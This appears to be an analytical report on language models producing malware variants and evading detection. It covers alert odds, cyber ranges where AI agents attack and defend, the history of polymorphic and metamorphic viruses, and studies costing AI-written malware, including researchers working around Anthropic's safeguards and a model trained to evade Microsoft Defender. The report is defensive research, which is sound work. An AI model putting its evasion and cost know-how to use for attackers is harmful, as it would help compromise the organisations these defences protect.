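Alerts most hinder attackers who need many attempts. An attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts will probably get in eventually if they almost never trigger a response, but probably won't if they trigger one half the time. Alerts matter much less against an attacker who succeeds on 60% of attempts.

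The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of eventual success are the odds for one attempt divided by d, so halving d doubles them. For p = 0.3, the odds for one attempt are 3 to 7, and at d = 0.5 the odds of eventual success are 6 to 7. Variants can help an attacker by lowering d, even if each new variant is no more likely to succeed, because a failure is less likely to end the campaign if defenders cannot connect the new variant with the last one. Lowering d from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the chance of eventual success from 46% to 90% with no change in p.

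By the same reasoning, a campaign lasts about 1.5 attempts on average when p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, so an attacker with thousands of cheap variants would use very few of them against that target. When p = 0.05 and d = 0.01, the average is about 17 attempts, and the cost of each one starts to matter.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p and d never change. AISI's capture-the-flag results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI published in the GPT-5.5 card, suggest that these assumptions can be far wrong. The model solved 52.4% of expert tasks on a single try and 71.4% within five tries. If every try at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved about 98% within five. A likely reason for the gap is that the model could solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Similarly, if a model cannot find a company's weaknesses, a hundred attempts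 may be no more likely to succeed than one.

Attackers may also learn from their failures, which raises p, and an alert that doesn't end the campaign may still put the defenders on guard. A real defence would also lower p by interrupting attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 46% therefore illustrates what alerts can do and is not an estimate for Mythos Preview.

### Ranges and products that fight back

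Researchers have begun to add defenders to the ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), language models played both sides. AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time unopposed and 0–55% of the time against AI defenders. In a military intelligence scenario, a defender based on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a corporate scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. These results support AISI's caution about undefended ranges, although an AI agent that constantly watches a small network may be more attentive than the defenders at many companies.

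Monitoring quality proved critical, and every successful move between machines depended on login credentials. An intruder who logs in with a genuine password may need no new malware at that stage, so variants would make little difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, bears more directly on variants because it showed that leading AI systems could, among other things, alter attack code to get past the defences on individual machines.

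OpenAI's EDR scenario also penalises a model that triggers too many defences at once by temporarily locking it out. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed the scenario, and GPT-5.5 passed. But the lockout delays the attack without ending it, and, again, a model needed only one success in 16 trials to pass. The model could also discover the network's detection rules along the way, which many real attackers could do only by luck.

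*BypassGym* (Yuan and Dong, 2026) tested five lightweight models against six commercial endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. Each model wrote programs to carry out one of three harmful tasks on a Windows computer protected by one of the products. A model succeeded if its program ran without the product blocking or stopping it. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash succeeded in 17 of 18 runs. Results also varied by product, with only 5 of 15 runs succeeding against Bitdefender.

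The result is important for variants because these models are well below the level at which developers usually worry about cyber thresholds. It has two weaknesses as a guide to real attacks. The test environment told each model what the product had detected, and an alarm that didn't stop the program would not have counted against the model, though in a real attack it might have brought an analyst to the computer. Real attackers can get some of this feedback by rehearsing on their own machines, where a failure alerts no one at the target. The formula above excludes these rehearsals because d applies only to attempts on the target itself.

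### Evasion scores over time

The longest public record of evasion scores comes from Irregular, whose short challenges include a category for avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. The table compares average success in that category with average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Model | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 53% |
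| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the report on Astra | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 52% |

Sol's evasion score differs by five points between the two reports, which is as large as any gap between models in the table, so the small differences between models mean little. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two categories, so both challenges it never solved must have been evasion challenges. Irregular had reported that Sol solved all 22.

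Sol succeeded on a little over half its evasion attempts, yet it eventually solved every challenge. Repetition clearly helped, but a failed evasion attempt would alert a real defender. Irregular's wider assessment of Sol also lists operational security, the skill of acting without being detected, among the model's limitations.

In early 2025 the pattern was the reverse. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The model solved 40% of the operational security challenges, which included evading detection, and 6.25% of the exploitation challenges. If each challenge belonged to only one group, those percentages correspond to 6 of 15 and 1 of 16. The researchers suggest that evasion was easier because it depended less on long sequences of flawless commands. Later models make fewer errors in such sequences, which could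 explain why exploitation overtook evasion, though the challenges have probably changed as well.

Astra's 52% on Irregular's challenges and a much smaller model's 17 successes in 18 in Yuan and Dong's test are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Irregular's challenges are of medium and high difficulty and may involve staying hidden throughout an operation, whereas Yuan and Dong tested whether one program would run. A developer that wanted evasion to count towards a threshold would have to specify which of these abilities it meant.

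### Where AI lowers the cost of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues go beyond success rates and ask at which stages of an attack a model would reduce the attacker's costs the most. They argue that the main cyber danger of advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of work that used to be slow or require rare skills. They propose something like a consumer price index, in which researchers would choose a "basket" of typical attacks and track the cost of each stage as models improve. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks to choose seven types for the basket, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

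Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. For each stage, they estimated the working days and money that a Google security specialist of median skill would need. To find the expensive stages, the researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

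| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization: preparing the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery: getting it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation: using a flaw to gain access | 10% | 4 |
| Installation: establishing a foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control: directing the malware remotely | 6% | 3 |
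| Actions on objectives: stealing or destroying | 18% | 5 |

The figures are estimates by a few people at one company, and a single attack can distort them. Without SolarWinds, the share for the last stage falls from 18% to 11%. The prominence of weaponization still matters here, because making a new variant repeats part of that stage. The researchers say AI could help, for example, by automatically producing polymorphic and metamorphic malware.

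If a model made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about a third less. The saving on a second attempt could be much larger, because the attacker has already studied the target and set up the servers, and most of the remaining cost may be in preparing and delivering a new variant. The survey priced each attack only once, so it can't measure this difference.

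The team's tests also fell short of its own proposal, which recommended measuring the time a model takes, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat a task against many targets. For Gemini, the team reported the share of challenges solved within 30 commands each and inferred possible savings from those scores. On that basis, it judged that current models mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not enable breakthroughs.

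Irregular has since measured cost more directly. On its multi-stage scenarios, the average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's system card. This is the cost of solving a challenge from the beginning, but an attacker whose malware has just stopped working would care more about the cost of producing the next working version.

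## How earlier self-changing malware was met

Virus writers began to automate the production of new attack variants in about 1990, and making the next working variant has taken little effort since. Defenders' success has usually depended on whether they could find something the attacker had left unchanged.

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other files. The first viruses made identical copies, so researchers could detect them by a sequence of bytes that every copy shared, called a signature. Virus writers then began to encrypt each copy with a new key. The short routine that decrypted the rest had to stay unencrypted, and at first it was the same in every copy. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, explains that most such routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. That was usually enough for a signature, although short signatures caused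 more false alarms.

### Mutation engines and the emulator

In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote a family of viruses whose decryption routine also changed. According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, the longest sequence a scanner could search for in the first few viruses was two bytes. Only 65,536 two-byte sequences exist, so a harmless file of 100,000 bytes would probably contain the same sequence by chance.

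Washburn's viruses didn't spread well. Polymorphic code first caused trouble for many users in April 1991, with a Swiss virus called Tequila. *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism* recounts that a friend of the virus's author stole it and put it on the master disks of his father, a software vendor.

In early 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, which generated a new decryption routine for each copy of a virus. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* says he gave it to other virus writers with instructions, so they no longer needed the skill to write such an engine. The first virus to use it, Pogue, appeared in January. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported in May that many scanners could not find it.

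But every virus built with MtE contained the same engine. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, found that he could detect the engine instead of the individual viruses. About four months after Pogue appeared, defenders therefore had a way to recognise viruses that used MtE, even ones nobody had written yet.

Some scanners still missed copies of MtE viruses. *A Discussion of Polymorphism* gives preliminary results from the researcher Vesselin Bontchev, who tested three scanners on one MtE virus. They missed 0.04%, 0.14% and 7.86% of its copies. Dr. Solomon's FindVirus missed the most. Alan Solomon had told The Christian Science Monitor that the MtE engine was "not a threat".

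Researchers disagreed about how much such gaps mattered. Virus Bulletin's *MtE Detection* (1992) describes one group that insisted on detecting every copy, because a single missed file could reinfect the whole machine. Ször and Ferrie explain how this happens in *Hunting For Metamorphic*. Suppose a scanner misses 10% of copies, and the user replaces every file it detects as infected with a clean backup. The virus infects the clean files again, and the scanner misses 10% of the new copies too. After n rounds, the share of files with an undetected infection is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% after ten rounds. Malware that doesn't copy itself, such as the false invoice, can't build up this way unless the attacker keeps sending new variants.

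Researchers often had to write a separate detection program by hand for each polymorphic virus, which could take days or months, and some vendors fell behind. *Comparative Review*, a test from the mid-1990s, found that IBM's commercial scanner detected 99.6% of the standard samples but 55.1% of the polymorphic ones. Another product, InocuLAN, detected 97.4% of the standard samples and 12.6% of the polymorphic ones.

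Several companies introduced a more general solution, called generic decryption, around 1995. The scanner runs a suspicious program in an emulator, waits for the virus to decrypt itself, and then searches the emulator's memory for a signature in the decrypted code. The complexity of the encryption makes little difference, because the virus removes it. Nachenberg reports that researchers could then add detection for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours, whereas virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine. He was not a neutral judge, since he developed Symantec's generic decryption scanner, but the method has lasted, and Microsoft's Defender still includes an emulator.

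Deciding when to stop the emulation is difficult, since users will not wait long for each file. Symantec describes a scheme that starts every file at a 10% probability of infection. The emulator raises or lowers this probability as the program runs, and stops when it reaches zero. A virus that behaves like harmless software for long enough can therefore escape detection. A few viruses already resisted generic decryption in 1996, and researchers had to go back to writing detection programs by hand for those.

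### Viruses without a constant core

An emulator is most useful against a virus with a constant core to expose. Around 2000, virus writers began to release metamorphic Windows viruses that had no constant core.

The number of forms a virus could take was a poor predictor of how hard it was to detect. Win32/Ghost, found in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines in each copy, allowing 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements. But Ször and Ferrie report that a scanner could still find it with ordinary search strings, because the code inside each subroutine remained recognisable. Win95/Zperm, from the same year, altered the sequence of instructions itself and never rebuilt a constant body, even in memory, so no search string could detect it.

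To detect a virus like Zperm reliably, an analyst had to write a routine that recovered the essential instructions from each altered copy. Perriot's *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* explores a more general approach. Optimising compilers simplify code to make it run faster, and the same techniques could remove a virus's superfluous changes.

Recovery time depended partly on how the vendor had built its scanner. Some vendors could ship a new detection routine with their regular signature updates, while others had to release a new version of the product, which could take weeks or months. Some never fully recovered. Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, regularly included an older metamorphic virus called ACG in its tests, and most products still missed it from time to time.

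Ször and Ferrie warn that detecting a single virus of this kind, even one known only from virus collections, could also slow scanning by 5–15%. If the slowdowns compounded, detecting ten such viruses would reduce scanning speed by 40–80%. Quicker methods, such as checking for the changes a virus makes to a file's layout, raised false alarms on harmless compressed programs.

Defenders had some luck, because metamorphic viruses were hard to write. A virus that rewrites itself has to take its own program apart, distinguish instructions from data, and reassemble the program so that it still works. Bugs kept many new polymorphic viruses from spreading at all, and the metamorphic viruses written for DOS, the system that preceded Windows, never became a significant problem for users. This history is therefore only weak evidence that defenders could have coped with large-scale metamorphic attacks.

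Scanners also often missed new viruses of any kind. AV-TEST's *Retrospective testing* (2002) estimated that most scanners' general rules detected between 15% and 55% of new viruses, although some marketing departments claimed 95%. It concluded that users needed updates at least once a week.

### Storm and the race against the signature

Weekly updates were of little use against Storm, which spread by email in 2007 and linked infected computers into a network the attackers controlled. The attackers kept changing the file on their own server, so people who downloaded it at different times could receive different versions. Virus Bulletin's *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables* (2007) calls this server-based polymorphism. A virus built with MtE carried its engine in each file it infected, so any researcher with a sample could study the engine, but defenders received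 only the output of Storm's engine.

The file changed about every 30 minutes, according to The Register (2007). On 21 August only 14 of 32 antivirus programs recognised the latest version. Computerwoche's *RSA* quotes an industry estimate of more than 40,000 distinct variants, which the attackers sent out in short bursts. A variant had often stopped circulating by the time vendors released a signature for it.

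If an attacker replaces a file every half hour and a new signature takes four hours to reach customers, the signature is eight versions out of date when it arrives. If it matches only the version it was written for, it protects almost nobody. To catch up, the defender must either get update latency (the time from the first sighting of a variant to protection against it) below half an hour or write signatures that also match later versions. Better update generalisation, the share of still unseen variants that an update catches, can therefore make up for a slow response.

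Some of Storm's behaviour was easier to recognise than its files. Virus Bulletin's *Malware storms* (2007) describes a newly infected computer that spent its first 20 minutes connecting to the attackers' network and then refreshed its list of contacts once an hour, generating a lot of traffic. Encrypting the file differently would not by itself have changed that pattern, so a company could look for the pattern in its network traffic without recognising the file.

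It's impossible to say how much of Storm's success came from changing the file, because the attackers also kept changing their servers and their bait, moving from PDF spam to electronic greeting cards and fake YouTube invitations (Schneier, 2007, *The Storm Worm*). Defenders had no clear moment of recovery like the introduction of the emulator, and Storm became one of the largest and longest-lived networks of its kind.

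### What the counts count

The published numbers of viruses and variants grew enormously over this period, but they do not all measure the same thing. In 1996 Symantec put the number of known viruses at more than 8,000, about 5% of them polymorphic. It counted a polymorphic virus once, however many forms it could take. Most known viruses existed mainly in researchers' collections, and only 20 polymorphic ones were spreading among users by the middle of the year.

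Later counts treat each distinct file as a separate item. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2016) counted more than 430 million new unique pieces of malware in 2015, up 36% on the year before. By that method, a virus that made a million copies of itself, each encrypted with a different key, would add a million to the total. The increase from thousands to hundreds of millions therefore mostly reflects automated changes to files and is a poor measure of how many different attacks people invented.

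Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2016) found that 99% of malware hashes appeared for 58 seconds or less, and most appeared only once. The figure measures the time between the first and last sighting of an identical file in Verizon's data, so an attack can continue for months even if each of its files appears for less than a minute. The report predates language models that could write malware, so a large number of unique files is poor evidence that attackers are using such models.

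### Signatures written by machine

If attackers produce variants automatically, defenders can try to produce signatures automatically too. Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) did this in *Polygraph*, for worms that break into computers by sending malicious data over a network. A worm can disguise most of that data, but some fragments must stay the same for the break-in to work, such as those the network protocol requires.

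Polygraph compared samples of suspicious traffic and combined several fragments into one signature. Each fragment alone would be too common in harmless traffic to be useful, but if three fragments each occur independently in 1% of that traffic, all three will occur together only once in a million cases. Polygraph's signatures caught the polymorphic worms in its tests with few false alarms.

However, attackers choose what the system learns from. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci et al., 2006) showed that a worm could spoil the signatures by sending decoy traffic along with each attack. *Paragraph*, published the same year by the team that created Polygraph, showed that an attacker could obstruct the learning even if the defender labelled every sample correctly. In another experiment, a worm written in PHP, a web programming language, evaded Polygraph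 and a similar system. Automation makes signatures faster to write, but it also gives attackers a predictable process to manipulate.

*Kizzle* (Stock, Livshits and Zorn, 2016) applied automatic signatures to exploit kits, packages of ready-made attacks on web browsers and their add-ons. The researchers observed that a kit's outer layer, which unpacks the rest, changed often, while the code inside changed little. Over three months in 2014, they recorded 13 small changes to the outer layer of a kit called Nuclear and only two changes to the code inside.

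Kizzle identifies a kit by its stable inner code and writes a signature from the changing outer layer. It first reduces each script to its grammatical elements, so that random variable names make no difference, and groups similar scripts. It then unpacks one script from each group and compares the contents with known kits. If they match, Kizzle finds a long sequence that all the packed scripts in the group share and turns it into a signature. Processing a day's data took about 90 minutes on 50 machines.

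The researchers compared Kizzle with a commercial antivirus product on data from August 2014. The table gives the number of malicious samples each missed.

| Exploit kit | Malicious samples | Commercial product missed | Kizzle missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 6,106 | 1,671 (27%) | 8 (0.1%) |
| Sweet Orange | 11,315 | 2 (0.02%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Angler | 40,026 | 4,213 (11%) | 196 (0.5%) |
| RIG | 1,409 | 30 (2%) | 144 (10%) |

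The rows add up to 5,916 misses for the commercial product, or 10%, and 349 for Kizzle, or 0.6%. The study lists the commercial total as 7,587, apparently because it counts Nuclear twice. Many of the commercial misses came from one small change. On 13 August, Angler's developers moved a piece of text that the product's signature depended on, and many samples went undetected until about 19 August.

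RIG was harder for Kizzle because it was rare and its code was short. The web addresses inside changed so often that up to half of its contents could differ from one day to the next. Kizzle raised 241 false alarms for RIG, compared with 11 for the commercial product.

The test probably slightly overstates how well both products detect attacks. To establish which samples were malicious, the researchers started with those that either product had flagged, then searched the rest for web addresses typical of known kits. An attack that escaped all these checks would not appear in the table. The attackers had also never encountered Kizzle, so they had no reason to adapt to it. Stock and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could test new wrappings against Kizzle's signatures until one got through, as with signatures written by hand.

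Signatures had little to do with the end of the Angler exploit kit. Trend Micro's *Exploit Kit* reports that Angler's developers kept updating it until police arrested 50 people accused of using it to distribute malware. Gooley (2016), in *Top Exploit Kit Activity Roundup*, reports that Angler activity stopped abruptly in early June 2016.

### What theory rules out

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a perfect virus detector is impossible. Fred Cohen proved it by contradiction in *Computer Viruses* (1987). Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if called harmless and wouldn't spread if called a virus.

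Nachenberg compares deciding when to stop an emulator to Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish. Similarly, a scanner can't always determine whether a program that has done nothing suspicious so far would eventually decrypt a virus.

But these proofs only rule out a detector that is right about every possible program. They don't establish how often a detector must be wrong about the programs people actually use, and one that makes very few mistakes on those can be very useful. A defender can also avoid having to decide whether a program is malicious by blocking anything suspicious or allowing only approved programs, though this stops some harmless ones too.

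In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) found that the decryption routines of polymorphic attack code vary so much that neither signatures nor statistical models were likely to describe the whole class. They recommended modelling normal data instead and treating departures from it as suspicious. Their finding is about how the code looks, so it doesn't rule out detecting the code by letting it decrypt itself in an emulator or by watching what it does.

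These limits already applied when defenders recovered from MtE, and language models don't make them stricter. The practical question is whether language models remove the particular weaknesses in earlier malware that defenders exploited.

### Language models and the missing engine

Malware could already change its bytes with almost no effort in 1992, so a language model that only changes the outer layer of known malware adds little. Rewriting the code inside is the greater danger. Exploit kit developers could alter the outer layer in minutes, but the inner code was harder to change, and they had often copied it from another kit. Stock and colleagues warned that automated rewriting of this inner code would make kits harder for Kizzle to track, and language models can do such rewriting. A kit that changed both layers with every version would be more like the Zperm virus than the Nuclear exploit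 kit.

A language model also avoids much of the difficulty that held back metamorphic viruses, because it can work from source code or a description instead of taking machine code apart. An early Windows virus, Win32/Apparition, used a crude form of this approach: it carried its own source code, added or removed useless instructions, and recompiled itself on any computer that had a compiler. Ször and Ferrie point out that source code is much easier to change than compiled code. A model can go further than Apparition did by restructuring the program.

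Detecting the engine worked well against MtE, but the approach carries over only partly to language models. As with Storm, the engine stays with the attacker and the defender sees only its output. But a model's output can have recognisable patterns, like the one that let a single signature match every program in the experiment by Hortea and colleagues. This resembles Wells's discovery, but MtE existed to disguise viruses, whereas many programmers use language models to write harmless software. A signature based only on a model's general style would flag their programs too. One based on how the model builds a particular kind of malware is less likely to flag harmless software but detects a narrower range of malware, and an attacker may be able to evade it by switching models.

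Language models have also changed the balance of effort between attackers and defenders. In the 1990s a virus writer might spend months building an engine that a researcher could defeat in an afternoon, and the writer then had to start again. An attacker with a language model doesn't have to build an engine, and can use the model just as well after defenders write a signature for one batch of variants. The attacker's main expense is now producing each working variant, including the attempts that fail.

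Behavioural detection carries over best, as Roedig and colleagues found when they monitored their rewritten scripts. But The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1992 that tools that watched for virus-like activity set off many false alarms, and about a decade later they were still less popular than scanners, which searched for known code. Scanners were good enough for most users as long as attackers left some of that code unchanged. If language models make it easy to change all of it, defenders will have to rely more on behavioural detection and accept more false alarms.

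## What it costs a language model to produce a working variant

The most detailed published estimate of the cost of a small working variant is $0.41 to $0.73. Hortea and colleagues reached it by having Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, write the same data-stealing program 200 times and recording what it took to get each version to work. Older mutation engines could change a program's appearance for almost nothing, so an attacker would pay this much to get a program that has a new structure and still works.

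### Two hundred versions of one program

The program had four parts. One found files of a given type, a second encrypted them, a third sent them to a server, and a short main script ran the other three in order. Opus wrote each part separately. Another instance of the model wrote tests for every part except the main script, and an ordinary program ran the tests and returned any errors for correction.

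The ordinary program tested each version of the main script by running the whole attack in an isolated folder of dummy files. It then decrypted the data that reached a mock server, compared it with the originals byte by byte, and counted only the versions that passed.

In half the runs, Opus received only a description of what the program had to do. In the other half, the researchers also told it to make each version different and gave it a summary of the versions it had already written.

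### How much the versions differed

The researchers measured the difference between programs in two ways. Structural distance is the number of changes needed to turn one program's grammatical structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger, so 0 means the same structure and 1 means almost nothing in common. Semantic distance uses a separate model trained on code, which converts each program into a list of numbers. Programs that do similar things tend to get similar lists.

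| Part of the program | Structural distance, no instruction to differ | Structural distance, told to differ | Semantic distance, no instruction | Semantic distance, told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Main script | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Opus produced most of the structural variety without being asked. Asking it to make the variants different had a large effect only on the main script, which it otherwise wrote in nearly the same way every time. The request did eliminate near-duplicates, though. Of the 100 encryption parts written without it, 89 belonged to one broad family of designs, whereas every part written with it had its own design and no two were closer than 0.26.

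Hortea and colleagues then checked whether software could sort the versions into families, as analysts do with large collections of malware. When Opus had been told to make the versions differ, the software left 88–93% of them ungrouped for every part except the one that sends files, where it left only 2%. But without that instruction, it still left 91% of the versions of the file-finding part ungrouped. The researchers also chose a new maximum distance for grouping in each comparison, so the percentages are hard to compare with one another. The results are good evidence that the versions are hard to group by structure, but much weaker evidence that the instruction made them harder to group.

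The versions written to differ formed a single group by semantic distance for every part except the main script. A group that contained every variant would be very useful for blocking the program if harmless programs fell outside it, since blocking doesn't require telling the variants apart. The study can't show whether they do, because it compared the malicious programs only with one another. The researchers regard the grouping as a problem for defenders, because a model that classes all the variants as alike can't tell them apart.

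### One signature for every version

The same 200 programs were easy to catch with static signatures. The researchers looked for short sequences of code that the versions shared, ignoring those containing only the programming language's ordinary vocabulary. For the sending part and the main script, one sequence matched all 100 versions in each half of the experiment. No part needed more than three signatures, and no part needed more than two among the versions written to differ.

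According to the paper's abstract, a single signature detects everything. This is fair for complete programs, since each includes a main script, but it doesn't hold for each part on its own.

Versions can differ greatly and still share a signature, because structural distance is averaged over the whole program, while a signature needs only one unchanged part to match. A high diversity score is therefore a poor guide to whether a variant will get past a defender.

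The result probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. The constant element was the set of names that the program's parts used to find and call one another. Hortea and colleagues write that the model treated these names as immutable, but their own specification had fixed them, because parts written separately have to fit together. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of malware built from separate parts, and provides little evidence about what the model could vary if it were free to. The researchers warn that code written as one piece would lack these fixed names, so a signature based on them would fail.

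They also had all 100 versions when they looked for shared code, whereas a defender who has just found a new attack may have only one or two copies and must guess which parts will recur. The study did not use a commercial detector or monitor the programs' behaviour, so its evidence on detection covers only what a signature could match in the text of the code.

Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues (2026) reach a more worrying conclusion in *Next-Gen metamorphism*. They compared commercial models from four developers with an older metamorphic engine and found that the models' variants were more diverse and better at evading signatures. Their tests included Alina, real malware that attacks payment terminals. The two studies are compatible if Coppolino and colleagues used signatures that predated the variants, since Hortea and colleagues derived theirs afterwards. But Coppolino and colleagues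 also argue that such variants take much less effort to produce than to detect, whereas in the Hortea experiment a defender with enough samples would have needed very little effort to detect them.

### Recalculating the bill

A run without errors took seven requests to the model, four to write the parts and three to write the tests. The average was 7.5 requests without the instruction to differ and 7.9 with it, so asking for variety added few attempts. Token use rose fivefold, however, because Opus had to read the summary of earlier versions each time. Reading is cheaper than writing, so the list price rose by a factor of only 2.6, from $0.44 to $1.16 per program. The lower published figures of $0.41 and $0.73 assume caching, a discount for text that repeats from one request to the next.

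These prices appear to be about three times too high. The 100 programs written without the instruction used 814,000 tokens, for which the study gives a list price of $44.17. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists the model at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Even if the model had written all of those tokens, they would have cost only about $20. The study's figures fit rates of $15 and $75. Its caching rate of $1.50 per million tokens is also three times the $0.50 Anthropic charges for Opus 4.7, which has the same basic prices as Opus 4.6.

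The published cost is also too low because the study's cost table leaves out the requests in which Opus wrote the tests, which were 44% of all requests. If a test request costs as much as the average code request in the runs without the instruction to differ, testing adds about 12 cents to each program at Anthropic's actual prices.

| Per working program | No instruction to differ | Told to differ |
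|---|---|---|
| Runs that needed no extra requests | 79 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Published cost at list price | $0.44 | $1.16 |
| Published cost with caching | $0.41 | $0.73 |
| Recalculated at Anthropic's list price, without tests | $0.15 | $0.39 |
| Recalculated, with an estimate for tests | $0.26 | $0.51 |

On the recalculated figures, $500 would buy nearly 1,000 working programs written to differ from one another. Prices have fallen since. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists the newer Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 per million tokens. At those prices, the two totals would fall to about 21 and 41 cents if the newer model used as many tokens.

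An attacker would have expenses beyond the model's fee. The researchers had to design and adjust the whole system, and in early trials the model often produced broken code. They also had to work around Anthropic's safeguards, and a criminal who did so would risk losing the account. The summary of earlier versions grows with each new one, so the average version might cost more in a run of 10,000 than in a run of 100. The model's fee is still small, and for a short program like this one, setup probably costs far more than generating the versions.

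### Why testing is part of the price

An attacker usually has to run a variant to find out whether it works. In the Hortea experiment, the model needed at least one extra request in 21 of the 100 runs without the instruction to differ, and in 37 of the 100 runs with it. An attacker who skipped the tests might have sent out broken programs at up to those rates, though some of the extra requests may have repaired a faulty test instead of a faulty program. Encryption caused the most trouble because the model had to invent a new method that could also be reversed.

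Errors in encryption are easy to miss. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built prototype ransomware whose code a language model writes during the attack. They tried two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The larger, with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), always wrote correct encryption code. The smaller, with 20 billion, wrote encryption code that ran in eight cases but was correct in only one of them. The attacker could usually have adapted the decryption tool to the mistake. In rare cases the encryption would have been weak, or the files would have been lost for good and the attacker couldn't have restored them in return for a ransom.

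Raz and colleagues estimated that a complete attack would use 23,000 tokens and cost about $0.70 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5. That is about $30 per million tokens, more than Anthropic charges even for Opus's output, so this estimate may be too high as well. It also includes choosing which files to attack and writing the ransom note, in addition to writing code. Raz and colleagues add that smaller open-weight models could reduce the cost to zero. The attacker would still need a computer to run these models, and the paper's own encryption results suggest that using them would require more testing.

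The trade-off is easy to write down. If each attempt costs a, each test costs t, and a share y of the attempts work, then

cost per working variant = (a + t) / y.

A cheap model with a low yield can therefore be more expensive than a costly model that nearly always succeeds.

### Small models and broken code

Hortea and colleagues measured how often seven small models produced a working program when the only task was finding files. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and all of them can run on an attacker's own computer. The five smallest never produced a working program. The second largest, with 500 million parameters, succeeded in about 0.5% of its attempts, and the largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480, or 5.1%.

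At that rate, a working file-finder takes about 20 attempts. Opus wrote the same part for about 5 cents at Anthropic's actual prices, so the small model would be cheaper only if each attempt cost less than about a quarter of a cent. The researchers conclude that such models are not viable for an attacker. That may be too strong for a single simple part, because a computer can test 20 programs almost as easily as one. The conclusion is more convincing for the whole attack. If all four parts had the same success rate and the attacker tested only the finished program, about one program in 150,000 would work.

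The small model, however, scored higher than Opus on the diversity measures. Its programs had an average structural distance of 0.45 and a semantic distance of 0.42, compared with 0.35 and 0.07 for the file-finding parts that Opus wrote without being told to differ. Hortea and colleagues attribute the higher scores to errors such as stray sentences in the code and calls to functions that don't exist. Two broken programs can be very different simply because they are broken in different ways.

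The explanation is incomplete, because the researchers say they measured the 126 programs they had counted as working. Either their test accepted some faulty programs or the faults did not stop the programs from running. Either way, the diversity score alone would have misled anyone who used it to rank how dangerous the models were.

The yield of small models matters for safeguards, because no company can monitor or block a model that runs on the attacker's own machine.

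### The cost of changing larger programs

The programs in the Hortea study were short scripts that Opus wrote from scratch. Real malware can be much longer. *LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the human effort needed to make variants of ten existing malicious programs of 230 to 8,031 lines. A model is more likely to break something in a program of 8,000 lines than in a short script, and a person may have to repair it.

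Legitimate software offers a rough comparison. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to alter programs so that other models find it harder to spot their weaknesses. Developing its rules took about 433 hours of running time and $731. Applying them to 40 programs then cost an average of $1.94 per program (median $1.31, range $0.20 to $9.01), and larger programs cost somewhat more. Spread over those 40 programs, the initial $731 would add about $18 to the cost of each. Spread over 1,000, it would add 73 cents.

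The new system took an average of 45 minutes per program, while an ordinary tool that disguises code without a language model took less than a minute. An attacker who needs only a superficial change therefore has no reason to use a language model.

### Paying to get past one product

A working variant can still fail to get past the victim's defences. In 2025 Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank trained an open-weight model to evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. It succeeded about 8% of the time, according to Mott's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Avery said that Anthropic's AI succeeded less than 1% of the time and DeepSeek's less than 0.5%. An attacker would need about 12 attempts per success with Avery's model, more than 100 with Anthropic's and more than 200 with DeepSeek's.

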